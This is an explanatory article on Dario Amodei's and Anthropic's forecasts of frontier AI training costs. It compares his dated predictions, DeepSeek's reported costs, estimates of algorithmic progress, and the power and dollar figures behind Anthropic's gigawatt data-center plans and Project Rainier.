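# What Dario Amodei and Anthropic have said about the cost of frontier training runs

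## Amodei's predictions of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion training runs

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Between 2023 and early 2025, he told interviewers that the cost of training a leading AI model, then about $100 million, would soon reach $1 billion and then $10 billion, and he spoke of $100 billion by around 2027. He gave these figures at different times and with varying degrees of certainty, and he wasn't always describing the cost of the same thing, though people often quote them as a single forecast.

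In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Amodei recalls earning a physics degree, going to graduate school in neuroscience, and then working in a speech recognition group at Baidu, at Google Brain for a year and at OpenAI for about five years. At OpenAI he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic with several colleagues. Midha remembers Amodei saying at the time that they could get by with "like $500". When Midha offered to find $500,000, Amodei explained that he meant $500 million.

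A training run is the computation that produces a model, as distinct from using the model afterwards. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from very large amounts of text and other data. Pretraining in late 2024 used tens of thousands of AI chips and often took months, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. Amodei said this stage was getting larger.

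### What "the cost of training" can mean

"The cost of a training run" can refer to at least three different sums. The final run cost is the cost of computing for the one run that produced a released model, excluding earlier experiments and failed attempts. The research compute cost covers all the computing a company uses to develop models, including experiments, failed attempts and final runs. The capital cost is the price of buying and building a cluster, a large group of AI chips linked to work on one job.

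An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a company builds a cluster of 20,000 chips, each costing $40,000 including its share of the building, cabling and cooling. The capital cost is 20,000 × $40,000, or $800 million. Suppose also that a chip rents for $2 an hour. If the run that produces the new model fills the cluster for 100 days (2,400 hours), the final run cost is 20,000 × 2,400 × $2, or $96 million. Researchers keep the chips busy for the rest of the year with trial runs and models they abandon, so the year's research compute comes to 20,000 × 8,760 × $2, or about $350 million. A journalist could report that the company spent $96 million, $350 million or $800 million on training, and each figure would be accurate for a different measure of cost. The company will also use the cluster for later models and paying customers for several years, so charging its whole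 price to one model would be a mistake.

Amodei has distinguished the cost of training a model from the cost of the research and development around it, though seldom in his own forecasts. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with a reputation for cheap training, had spent a few million dollars on the model itself but billions on the surrounding research and development. He added that it owned roughly as many chips as its American rivals.

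### Why he expected spending to grow

Amodei bases these predictions on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when developers train them with more computing power and data, using relatively simple algorithms. He and his colleagues measured this trend when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Better models have more economic value, which gives companies a reason to pay for larger training runs.

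Amodei has acknowledged that this is an extrapolation. He told Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the idea that the next two years will be like the last ten.

### The forecasts in date order

The earliest figure comes from an Anthropic pitch deck for investors, which the news site TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. According to an excerpt of TechCrunch's report in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic planned to build a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), tentatively called "Claude-Next", that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available. It expected to spend $1 billion on the model over 18 months. That is the budget for a whole project, so it is closer to a figure for research compute than to the cost of a final training run.

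In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast from 8 August, Amodei expected the money going into the largest models to rise "by like a factor of 100 or something", but he gave no year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the leading models of the day had cost about $100 million, and Amodei agreed with the order of magnitude "in very broad terms". A hundredfold increase would bring the cost to about $10 billion. Patel, rather than Amodei, used the phrase "$10 billion training runs" when he asked how Anthropic would cope with them in two to three years. Amodei did not dispute the premise. He said Anthropic could give up on the most advanced models if they cost too much, or find a way to pay and accept the trade-offs. He also said that he was describing what the economy would do if left to itself, and that safety concerns or governments might slow the growth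 in spending.

By the time *Improving AI* appeared on 25 September 2023, Amodei had given years for his predictions. He said the most expensive models cost about $100 million, "plus or minus a factor of 2". He expected several companies to have models costing on the order of $1 billion in 2024, and expected the cost to reach several billion dollars in 2025, "perhaps even $10B".

Amodei's clearest statement came on 12 April 2024, in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an episode of the *New York Times* podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. In a blog's copy of the transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he multiplies the number of chips by the time they run and treats the result as a dollar value, because companies usually rent chips by the hour. The $96 million example above uses the same calculation, so his figures are most naturally read as the costs of final training runs. He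 said that then-current models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models in training, due out later in 2024 or early in 2025, cost closer to $1 billion. He expected the cost to move toward "$5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

Klein extended the sequence to $100 billion and asked whether such costs would shut out everyone except the biggest players. Amodei said he basically agreed, and that anyone who wanted to build a leading model would have to be a large company, partner with one, or get the money from a government. He did not repeat the $100 billion figure.

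Ten weeks later he used it himself, in an interview for "In Good Company", the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In the interview, released on 26 June 2024 as *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, he said that if funding for models goes to "10 or a hundred billion" and algorithms and chips keep improving, there is a good chance of models that outdo most people. He added, about the money, "I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". So he expected the spending, and the "ifs" apply mainly to the capabilities. But "10 or a hundred" covers a tenfold range, and spending that reached $10 billion in 2026 and rose no further would arguably fit the prediction. The host followed up only on the lower number, and Amodei replied that training of models on the order of $10 billion could start sometime in 2025. At the time of the interview, Anthropic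 had raised a little over $8 billion in total, less than the cost of one such model.

In the Fridman interview of 11 November 2024, Amodei started from a higher figure. He guessed that most frontier companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, plus or minus a factor of three, for models that existed or were in training. (Two months later, he wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that one of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.) He expected a few billion in 2025 and thought that 2026 "may" bring more than $10 billion. He said that by 2027 the companies would probably have "ambitions to build hundred billion dollar clusters", and that he thought all of this would actually happen.

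At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei recalled the old forecast about models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, adding "which now we're getting to", but gave no new target. He said the amount companies were willing to spend had been rising roughly tenfold a year. Separately, he said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were heading toward chips worth tens of billions of dollars or more.

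| Date | Source | Cost at the time | Forecast | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Anthropic pitch deck, in Slashdot | Not given | $1 billion over 18 months | Spending to build one frontier model |
| 8 August 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast | About $100 million | About 100 times more, no year | Money spent on the largest models |
| 25 September 2023 | Amodei and Midha | About $100 million | $1 billion in 2024; several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | Cost of a model |
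| 12 April 2024 | The Ezra Klein Show | About $100 million; about $1 billion for models in training | $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Cost of a model, as chips times rental time |
| 26 June 2024 | Norges Bank Investment Management | About $100 million; about $1 billion for models in training | $10 or $100 billion in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" | Funding for models, partly conditional |
| 11 November 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | About $1 billion | A few billion in 2025; perhaps above $10 billion in 2026; $100 billion by 2027 | Models at first, clusters for the $100 billion |
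| March 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | "Getting to" $10 billion | No target; recent growth of about ten times a year | Cost of a model; spending in general |

### From models to clusters

Amodei applied the $100 billion figure to models only in the Oslo remark, where it was one end of a range. When he gave the figure a firmer date in November, he applied it to clusters, probably partly because of the question. Fridman had asked about the expense of "building bigger and bigger data centers", and Amodei's answer moved from companies to models to clusters. DCD, a trade publication for the data center industry, reported the remark as a forecast of $100 billion data centers and mentioned it alongside OpenAI's known wish for a data center at that price.

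A $100 billion cluster in 2027 is a much weaker prediction than a $100 billion training run in 2027. With the proportions of the invented example, a cluster that cost $100 billion would support a hundred-day final run worth about $12 billion, and even a run that filled it for a whole year would come to only about $44 billion. Real proportions differ because chip prices and rents change, but the gap is large on any plausible numbers. A $100 billion cluster would fit fairly well with final runs that had only just passed $10 billion.

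Amodei's dates also moved, though less noticeably. In September 2023 he said a $10 billion model was possible in 2025. In April 2024 he gave the window as 2025 and 2026, and in November 2024 he said it "may" happen in 2026. That is a slip of about a year in fourteen months, which is modest for this kind of forecasting, but it means there is no single timetable to hold him to. His growth rates also differ. Going from $100 million in 2023 to $10 billion in 2025 requires a tenfold rise each year, the same rate he mentioned in March 2025. Going from $1 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, as he told Fridman, requires a rise of about 4.6 times a year, and even that overstates the growth because it compares the cost of models in 2024 with the cost of clusters in 2027.

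### What the money was supposed to buy

In Oslo, Amodei said this spending could produce models "better than most humans at most things" if algorithms and chips also kept improving.

Amodei gave Klein a more mechanical explanation of why extra scale would help. A junior software engineer's task, or planning a child's birthday party, can involve a chain of 20 or 30 actions, and a mistake in any of them may spoil the result. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a chain of 30 about 21 percent of the time (0.95^30). At 99.9 percent per step, the level Amodei mentioned, it succeeds about 97 percent of the time. The small gains in reliability he expected from larger models could therefore turn a program that answers questions into one that completes tasks. He guessed that this would take one to four more generations of models, or 3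 to 24 months, along with some new work on algorithms and safety.

His evidence in the Fridman interview was the recent pace of progress. On SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, the best score had risen from 3 or 4 percent to about 50 percent in ten months, and he thought 90 percent was likely within another year. If that pace continued, models would surpass the best human professionals within a few years. DCD's report on the interview noted, however, that OpenAI and Google had both found signs of limits to what extra computing and data could do. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields were two to four years away.

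Amodei told Fridman that if a $100 billion cluster still provided too little computing power, developers would need either even more scale or a way to get the same capability more efficiently.

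## Why cheaper training leads to more spending, according to the DeepSeek essay

The following month, DeepSeek released its V3 model, an example of greater efficiency. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, when Amodei had just guessed that most frontier companies were working at a scale of about $1 billion. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3 so that the model reasoned in steps before answering. R1 drew a great deal of public attention, and shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell about 17 percent.

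In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month, Amodei argued that companies spend more on training when it gets cheaper, because they put the savings into smarter models. Many commentators had concluded instead that AI companies would need fewer chips.

### Scaling, multipliers and reinforcement learning

Amodei starts from the scaling curve, the relation between what a company spends on training and how capable the model becomes. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Each tenfold increase in spending raises capability by a similar amount.

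New ideas, such as a change to the model's design or a way to run it more efficiently on its chips, shift this curve. Amodei calls such an idea a "compute multiplier". A 2x multiplier lets a company reach 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and once in a while finds one of about 10x. New generations of chips also shift the curve. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone shifted it by about 1.68x a year. His guess for 2025 was "maybe ~4x/year".

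Companies also sometimes change what they scale. Until 2023, they mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and they were still spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", a short period in which several companies could make good reasoning models cheaply if they already had a strong pretrained model. He expected this period to end as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

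### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that he said cost "a few $10M's to train". He reasoned that if costs fall 4x a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have been 3 to 4 times cheaper to train by the time of the essay. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that the older methods could have reached V3's level for half of Sonnet's cost. Combining the 4x and 2x reductions, he concluded that V3 would have been "on trend" if it cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier.

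Amodei withheld the exact cost of Sonnet, so his claim that DeepSeek was on trend "at best" is hard to check. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much as V3. The eightfold saving would put Sonnet's cost at about $45 million. "At best" implies a lower figure, but readers have to trust him on that. They can accept with less trust his broader point that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because any figure in the tens of millions supports it for Sonnet.

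The eightfold figure also slightly favors his argument. He described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and over that period a 4x yearly rate makes training only 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper. The allowance for V3's weaker performance raises the expected saving to 4.5 to 6.3 times.

DeepSeek's number looks plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Amodei accepted the figure too, though he noted that outsiders could verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek had trained it on.

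### How good is the 4x guess?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has published estimates of the same trend. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing needed for a given level of pretraining performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to 2.7x a year, which Epoch usually rounds to 3x. In Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho raised his best guess to 10x a year when later stages of training are included. He gave an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x and called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

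The table applies these rates to the 7-to-10-month gap and keeps Amodei's 2x allowance. The last column shows the expected saving multiplied by V3's reported cost.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Origin of the rate | Expected saving for V3 | Cost of Sonnet if V3 was on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | Amodei's team, 2020 | 2.7 to 3.1 times | $15 to $17 million |
| 3x | Epoch AI, 2024 | 3.8 to 5.0 times | $21 to $28 million |
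| 4x | Amodei, 2025 | 4.5 to 6.3 times | $25 to $35 million |
| 10x | Epoch AI, 2026 | 7.7 to 13.6 times | $43 to $76 million |

"A few $10M's" is compatible with any rate from about 3x to 10x, so Amodei's view of V3 as ordinary progress doesn't depend on 4x being exactly right. Some estimates would even make V3 look expensive. One is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which concerns the cost of matching a capability that another model has already reached, as DeepSeek was doing.

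Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), thinks the 4x figure is far too high as a measure of better algorithms. Seven years at that rate would make training about 16,000 times cheaper, but he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer design itself, account for perhaps 10x. He suspects double-counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, see the share of their capacity it can use fall from 60 percent to 40, and then get back to 60 through clever engineering. Amodei might count that as a 1.5x multiplier, although the company has only recovered what it lost.

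Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models. Amodei also wrote that the rate had probably sped up since 2020, although Byrnes thinks the total gain would still be at least 3,000x on this reading. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Amodei's multipliers include engineering and new chips, which is reasonable for measuring how many dollars a model costs. That is less reasonable for V3, because little of its saving can have come from newer hardware. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which American export controls allowed in 2022 and banned in October 2023.

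In September 2026, Roodman and Bye (2026) reported a much faster rate for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They found that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13x a year. They measured inference, the cost of running a finished model, so their figure can't confirm or refute a guess about training. Prices also reflect competition. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when a level of performance is new, and they found the decline slows from 75x a year at first to 4.7x two years later.

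Even for inference, the rate of decline depends on what one measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1. But the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models produced more text for each task, which cancelled the savings.

### One model's cost and a company's spending

The $5.576 million is the cost of the final training run. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and says in its report that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. Allen also told Congress that the figure excludes the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run.

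Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of the reported total. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American companies, though he said he couldn't be certain that the reports were true. The $1 billion is the capital cost of all the chips, not the cost of training V3.

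Eight months later, DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in the supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The total was $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour, and an updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the same figure. Of this, $202,000 went on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, $10,000 on creating training data and $82,000 on R1 itself.

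The $294,000 disclosed for training R1 covered only the work done on top of V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the disclosure as a refutation of Amodei's forecast that a model could cost $100 billion, but the two stages together cost about $5.9 million, and that still excludes trial runs on a smaller model. The R1 stage cost about 5 percent as much as V3, which bears out Amodei's comment in January that making R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap".

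### When companies reinvest the savings

If a company that spends $100 million on a model finds a way to train four times as efficiently, it can either spend $25 million for the same performance or keep spending $100 million for a better model. On Amodei's illustrative curve, the first model would solve 60 percent of important coding tasks and the second about 72 percent. Amodei wrote that companies choose the smarter model, limited only by their finances.

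This explains why spending wouldn't fall, but a rise needs a further assumption. On a curve of this shape, going from $100 million to $1 billion adds 20 percentage points with or without the multiplier. If each point is worth the same amount of money, the company has no more reason to spend $1 billion than it had before. Its budget grows only if points become more valuable as models improve, and shrinks if they become less valuable. Amodei clearly expects them to become more valuable, and his argument to Klein that small gains in reliability let models finish long tasks is one reason they would.

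Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* puts the same condition in economic terms. The effect on spending depends on how readily buyers substitute AI for other things when its price falls, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending, and if it is below 1, a smaller share. While AI is a small part of the economy, cutting its price to a quarter would roughly double spending on it at an elasticity of 1.5, and halve it at 0.5.

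As computing became vastly cheaper, American spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch suggests that the market had become saturated, much as people with one mobile phone gain little from a second. The market for AI could also become saturated if AI stays at the level of a good chatbot. Epoch expects AI to avoid this because it might do the work of employees, and wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP, a hundred times the share spent on computing hardware.

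The record so far partly supports Amodei's argument. Spending on AI computing grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. That growth doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because companies might have spent more anyway.

Efficiency also encourages spending more directly, because some improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company can get gains like these only by paying for bigger runs. However, the experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics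 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they were scaling up.

Companies also need the money. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, part of *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing. But in June Epoch had found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow or draw on reserves to keep increasing their capital spending.

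Companies can reinvest their savings without making any single run more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. So Amodei could be right that companies spend their savings on better models but wrong about how fast the cost of a final training run will rise.

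### The forecast for 2026 and 2027

Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that DeepSeek's models didn't change this forecast because he had already allowed for falling costs. The tens of billions would buy chips, so they are a capital cost. His figures for DeepSeek imply a price of about $20,000 per chip, so two million chips would cost about $40 billion. That is less than the $100 billion clusters he had mentioned to Fridman two months earlier, but "at least" means the forecast doesn't rule them out.

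Amodei was certain that several American companies would have enough chips. He thought American export controls would determine whether China did too, and the essay's stated purpose was to defend those controls. He also competes with DeepSeek, so he had two reasons to play down its achievement. But other sources support his main points about cost. DeepSeek disclosed in its own report that its figure excluded research costs, and Epoch independently judged V3's efficiency to be in line with past progress.

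Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies is weaker. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which also argues for stronger controls, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint. Liang's remark supports Amodei's view that the controls work, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim about DeepSeek's resources.

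## Electricity and chips in "Build AI in America" and Project Rainier

In July 2025, six months after the DeepSeek essay, Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, a set of proposals for the US government that states the company's expectations for training in gigawatts (GW) of electricity. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW data center for one in 2028. It put no price on either, but the power a data center can draw limits how many chips it can hold, so readers can convert gigawatts into rough dollar costs and compare them with Amodei's forecasts.

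### Where the 2, 5 and 50 GW figures come from

Anthropic wrote that leading developers and other experts expected a single state-of-the-art model to need a 5 GW data center by 2028 to 2030, and that this matched its own projections. Anthropic chose the early end of that range, but it didn't publish its projections, so outsiders can't check the calculation. Its source for the other developers' views is an article by a law firm.

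The figure of 20 to 25 GW for all frontier training in the US comes from multiplying 5 GW per site by four or five companies with one site each. Anthropic added that many people expected inference to need at least as much computing and energy as training. Doubling the training figure gives 40 to 50 GW, close to Anthropic's total of "at least 50 gigawatts" for all American AI by 2028.

Anthropic reached that total differently, using forecasts for the whole industry. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, forecast in March 2024 that AI would need about 80 GW worldwide by 2028, including 56 GW in the US. RAND extrapolated 117 GW worldwide from trends in chip production. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, estimated that American data centers of all kinds would use 74 to 132 GW, most of it for AI. The US accounts for almost half of the power that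 data centers use worldwide, so the American share of RAND's figure would be somewhat below 60 GW.

These forecasts measure different things. SemiAnalysis counted servers and networking equipment but not cooling, while Lawrence Berkeley included non-AI data centers. Forecasts had also risen quickly. In 2023 Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, had predicted that AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028, less than a sixth of RAND's later figure. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree, and its 50 GW figure is fairly cautious given the newer estimates.

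### The condition about the energy sector

Anthropic expected the 2 GW and 5 GW training runs "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential", but wrote in the same document that the country was not on track to do so. New power plants typically waited four to six years for permission to connect to the grid. A gigawatt-scale data center could take up to two years to build, so a site opening in 2028 would need its permits by 2026. China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US.

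Anthropic wanted the government to lease federal land for data centers, speed up environmental reviews and use federal powers to approve transmission lines. High estimates of future demand help make the case for these measures. The condition also makes the forecast hard to test. If nobody has trained a model in a 5 GW data center by the end of 2028, Anthropic can say that the permits came too late.

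The growth of data centers so far fits Anthropic's dates quite well. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A site with 1 GW in October 2026 that grew at this rate would reach 2 GW in August 2027 and 5 GW in September 2028. This supports the forecast for the size of data centers, but it doesn't show whether a company would use a whole site of that size for one training run.

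Anthropic was later vaguer about timing. In a pledge to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers, it wrote that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW "over the next several years" and that training one frontier model would "soon" require gigawatts. The pledge repeats the call for permitting reform but omits the 2028 deadline, perhaps only because it is a short public statement.

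### Project Rainier

Anthropic already had a gigawatt-scale project under way with Amazon, which is both an investor in the company and a supplier of its computing. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024), published that December, announced a cluster named Project Rainier. It would spread the training of models across hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs itself, and would have more than five times the exaflops that Anthropic had used to train its current models. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.)

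Amazon declared Project Rainier fully operational in October 2025, with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Each group of 64 chips forms one large server, and a separate network connects these servers within and between data centers. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year, for both training and inference.

The largest site is near New Carlisle, Indiana, on what was farmland until 2024. Weise and Metz, in *At Amazon’s biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI*, reported in June 2025 that Amazon had built seven data centers there, planned around 30, and had designed the complex for Anthropic alone. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its chip work with Amazon, told them the company could use the site to train a single system: "If you want to do one big run, you can do it."

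In *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that Claude was already running on a million chips when Project Rainier opened, and that most of them were used for inference. Anthropic used some of the chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more computing. A person familiar with the project told Albergotti that it was spread across Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, and an Amazon engineer told him that it needed roughly a gigawatt in total.

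Amazon's "five times" compares the speed of two clusters, measured in exaflops, not the amount of computing that went into two models. A new model would get five times the computing only if Anthropic gave it the whole of Rainier for as long as the earlier run had lasted. If training instead got half the chips for ten hours a night, it would use about 21 percent of the cluster's capacity. On a cluster five times as large, that is roughly the same as the old cluster running around the clock. These proportions are invented, since Albergotti gave no exact shares, but they show how sharing the cluster could use up the entire increase.

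Rainier is a training cluster in that Amazon designed it to be capable of very large training runs, but its size should not be treated as the size of a training run. Sharing chips between training and inference also complicates the estimates in *Build AI in America*, where Anthropic described training as concentrated in a few huge sites and inference as spread over smaller ones near customers. If the same chips can serve users by day and train models at night, the two needs partly overlap, and adding 20 to 25 GW for one to a similar amount for the other overstates the total.

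### Does the $11 billion for the Indiana site include chips?

Amazon's figure for the cost of New Carlisle is $11 billion. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimated $39.3 billion for a site with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to servers and networking equipment. Epoch projects that the site will reach 1,925 megawatts and $72.9 billion in early 2028.

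The difference in the number of buildings accounts for only $4.8 billion of the $28.3 billion gap. The $11 billion was for 16 buildings, whereas Epoch's $39.3 billion covers 18 and its projection covers 32. Epoch estimates 910 megawatts and $34.5 billion for the first 16 alone.

Chips probably explain nearly all of the rest. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. At those rates, the first 16 buildings would have cost about $10.9 billion without the computing equipment, almost exactly what Amazon promised. The equipment would have added about $23.7 billion.

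Public documents also suggest but do not confirm that the $11 billion covers the buildings and not the computing equipment. In *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024), Indiana's economic development agency, the IEDC, mentioned that the data centers would contain servers but did not say whether the $11 billion would pay for them. According to Inside Indiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*, the county halved the property tax on 16 building "shells" for ten years and exempted 85 percent of the value of the equipment under a separate measure. Mazurek (2024), in *St. Joseph County officials eye tax breaks for massive Amazon data center*, explained that state law required a separate agreement for computing equipment. Weise and Metz describe the $11 billion as a promise, made in the tax deal, to build 16 buildings.

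Amazon later announced another $15 billion for 2.4 GW of data centers elsewhere in Indiana, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. That is far too little to fill them with AI chips at anything like Epoch's prices. It is also well below Epoch's $12 billion for construction, even allowing for the cooling that Amazon's gigawatts probably include. Either Amazon leaves more than chips out of its announced sums, or it builds more cheaply than Epoch assumes. The close match at New Carlisle is therefore partly luck, though the $11 billion still very likely excludes the chips.

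Epoch's own figure is also uncertain. Epoch estimated the site's power from satellite images, permits and public statements, then multiplied it by a standard rate that it uses for every type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* bases the number of servers on the specifications of an Nvidia system, but New Carlisle uses Amazon's chips, on which Amazon doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch also estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That uncertainty alone would allow a cost anywhere from $28 billion to $55 billion.

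The last two buildings may not be running yet. Epoch assumed they were, using a rule of thumb about how long Amazon takes to finish a building after the roof is on. But according to Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a trade directory of data centers, Amazon confirmed in November 2026 that seven of the nine buildings on the northern campus were operating, with the last two to follow in the first half of 2027. If so, the better estimate for late 2026 is 910 megawatts and $34.5 billion.

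Amazon paid the capital cost of New Carlisle, whatever the exact sum. It owns the chips and rents their computing power to Anthropic, so that cost appears in Anthropic's spending only gradually, as rent.

### From gigawatts to dollars

At Epoch's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centers for the training runs in *Build AI in America* would cost about $76 billion at 2 GW and about $190 billion at 5 GW. Dividing Epoch's cost for New Carlisle by its power gives the same rate, but this doesn't confirm the rate, because Epoch used it to calculate the cost.

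These are capital costs. If a final training run occupies the whole site for 100 days and the owner writes off the site evenly over five years (1,825 days), the run accounts for about 5.5 percent of the site's capital cost. That is about $4 billion for the 2 GW run in 2027 and $10 billion for the 5 GW run in 2028.

Each of these assumptions can change the answer. The table alters one at a time.

| Assumption | 2 GW run (2027) | 5 GW run (2028) |
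|---|---|---|
| Starting case: IT power, whole site for 100 days, five-year write-off | $4.2 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Gigawatts refer to total site power | $3.3 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Run uses half the site | $2.1 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Buildings last 20 years, equipment five | $3.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Everything written off over three years | $6.9 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Operating costs added | $4.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
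| Developer rents the site at 12 percent of its price for 100 days | $9.1 billion | $22.8 billion |

The starting case treats Anthropic's gigawatts as IT power. Anthropic wrote only of "capacity", which could equally mean the site's total power, including cooling. From the air permit for the planned expansion at New Carlisle, Epoch AI estimates total power of 2.3 GW, compared with 1.925 GW for the computing equipment. If Anthropic meant total site power, Epoch's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt would reduce the price of the two data centers to $60 billion and $150 billion.

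Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a higher figure, $44 billion per gigawatt, mostly because it counts only the servers' power. Epoch assumes that IT power is 1.14 times server power, so $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

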